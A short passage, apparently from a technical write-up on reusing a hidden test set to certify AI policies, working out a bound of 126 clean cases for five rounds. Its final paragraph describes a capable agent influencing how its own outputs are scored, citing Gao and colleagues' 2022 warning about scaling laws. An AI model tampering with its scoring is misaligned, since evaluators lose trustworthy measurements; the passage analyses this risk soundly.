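One hidden test set can serve several rounds if a program can grade new outputs against stored reference answers. Someone outside the development team runs the tests and reports only whether each policy passed. Over five rounds, these reports can lead the developers to at most 31 different policies, so dividing the 5% chance of error among 31 covers every policy they could test. This requires 126 clean cases in total (own derivation). The developers must set the number of rounds in advance and not see the cases or the individual failures.

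Neither repair is enough if a capable agent can influence how its outputs are scored, because the score's errors then depend on what the agent does to the scoring process and no longer come from a fixed distribution. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to influence their scores this way, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.
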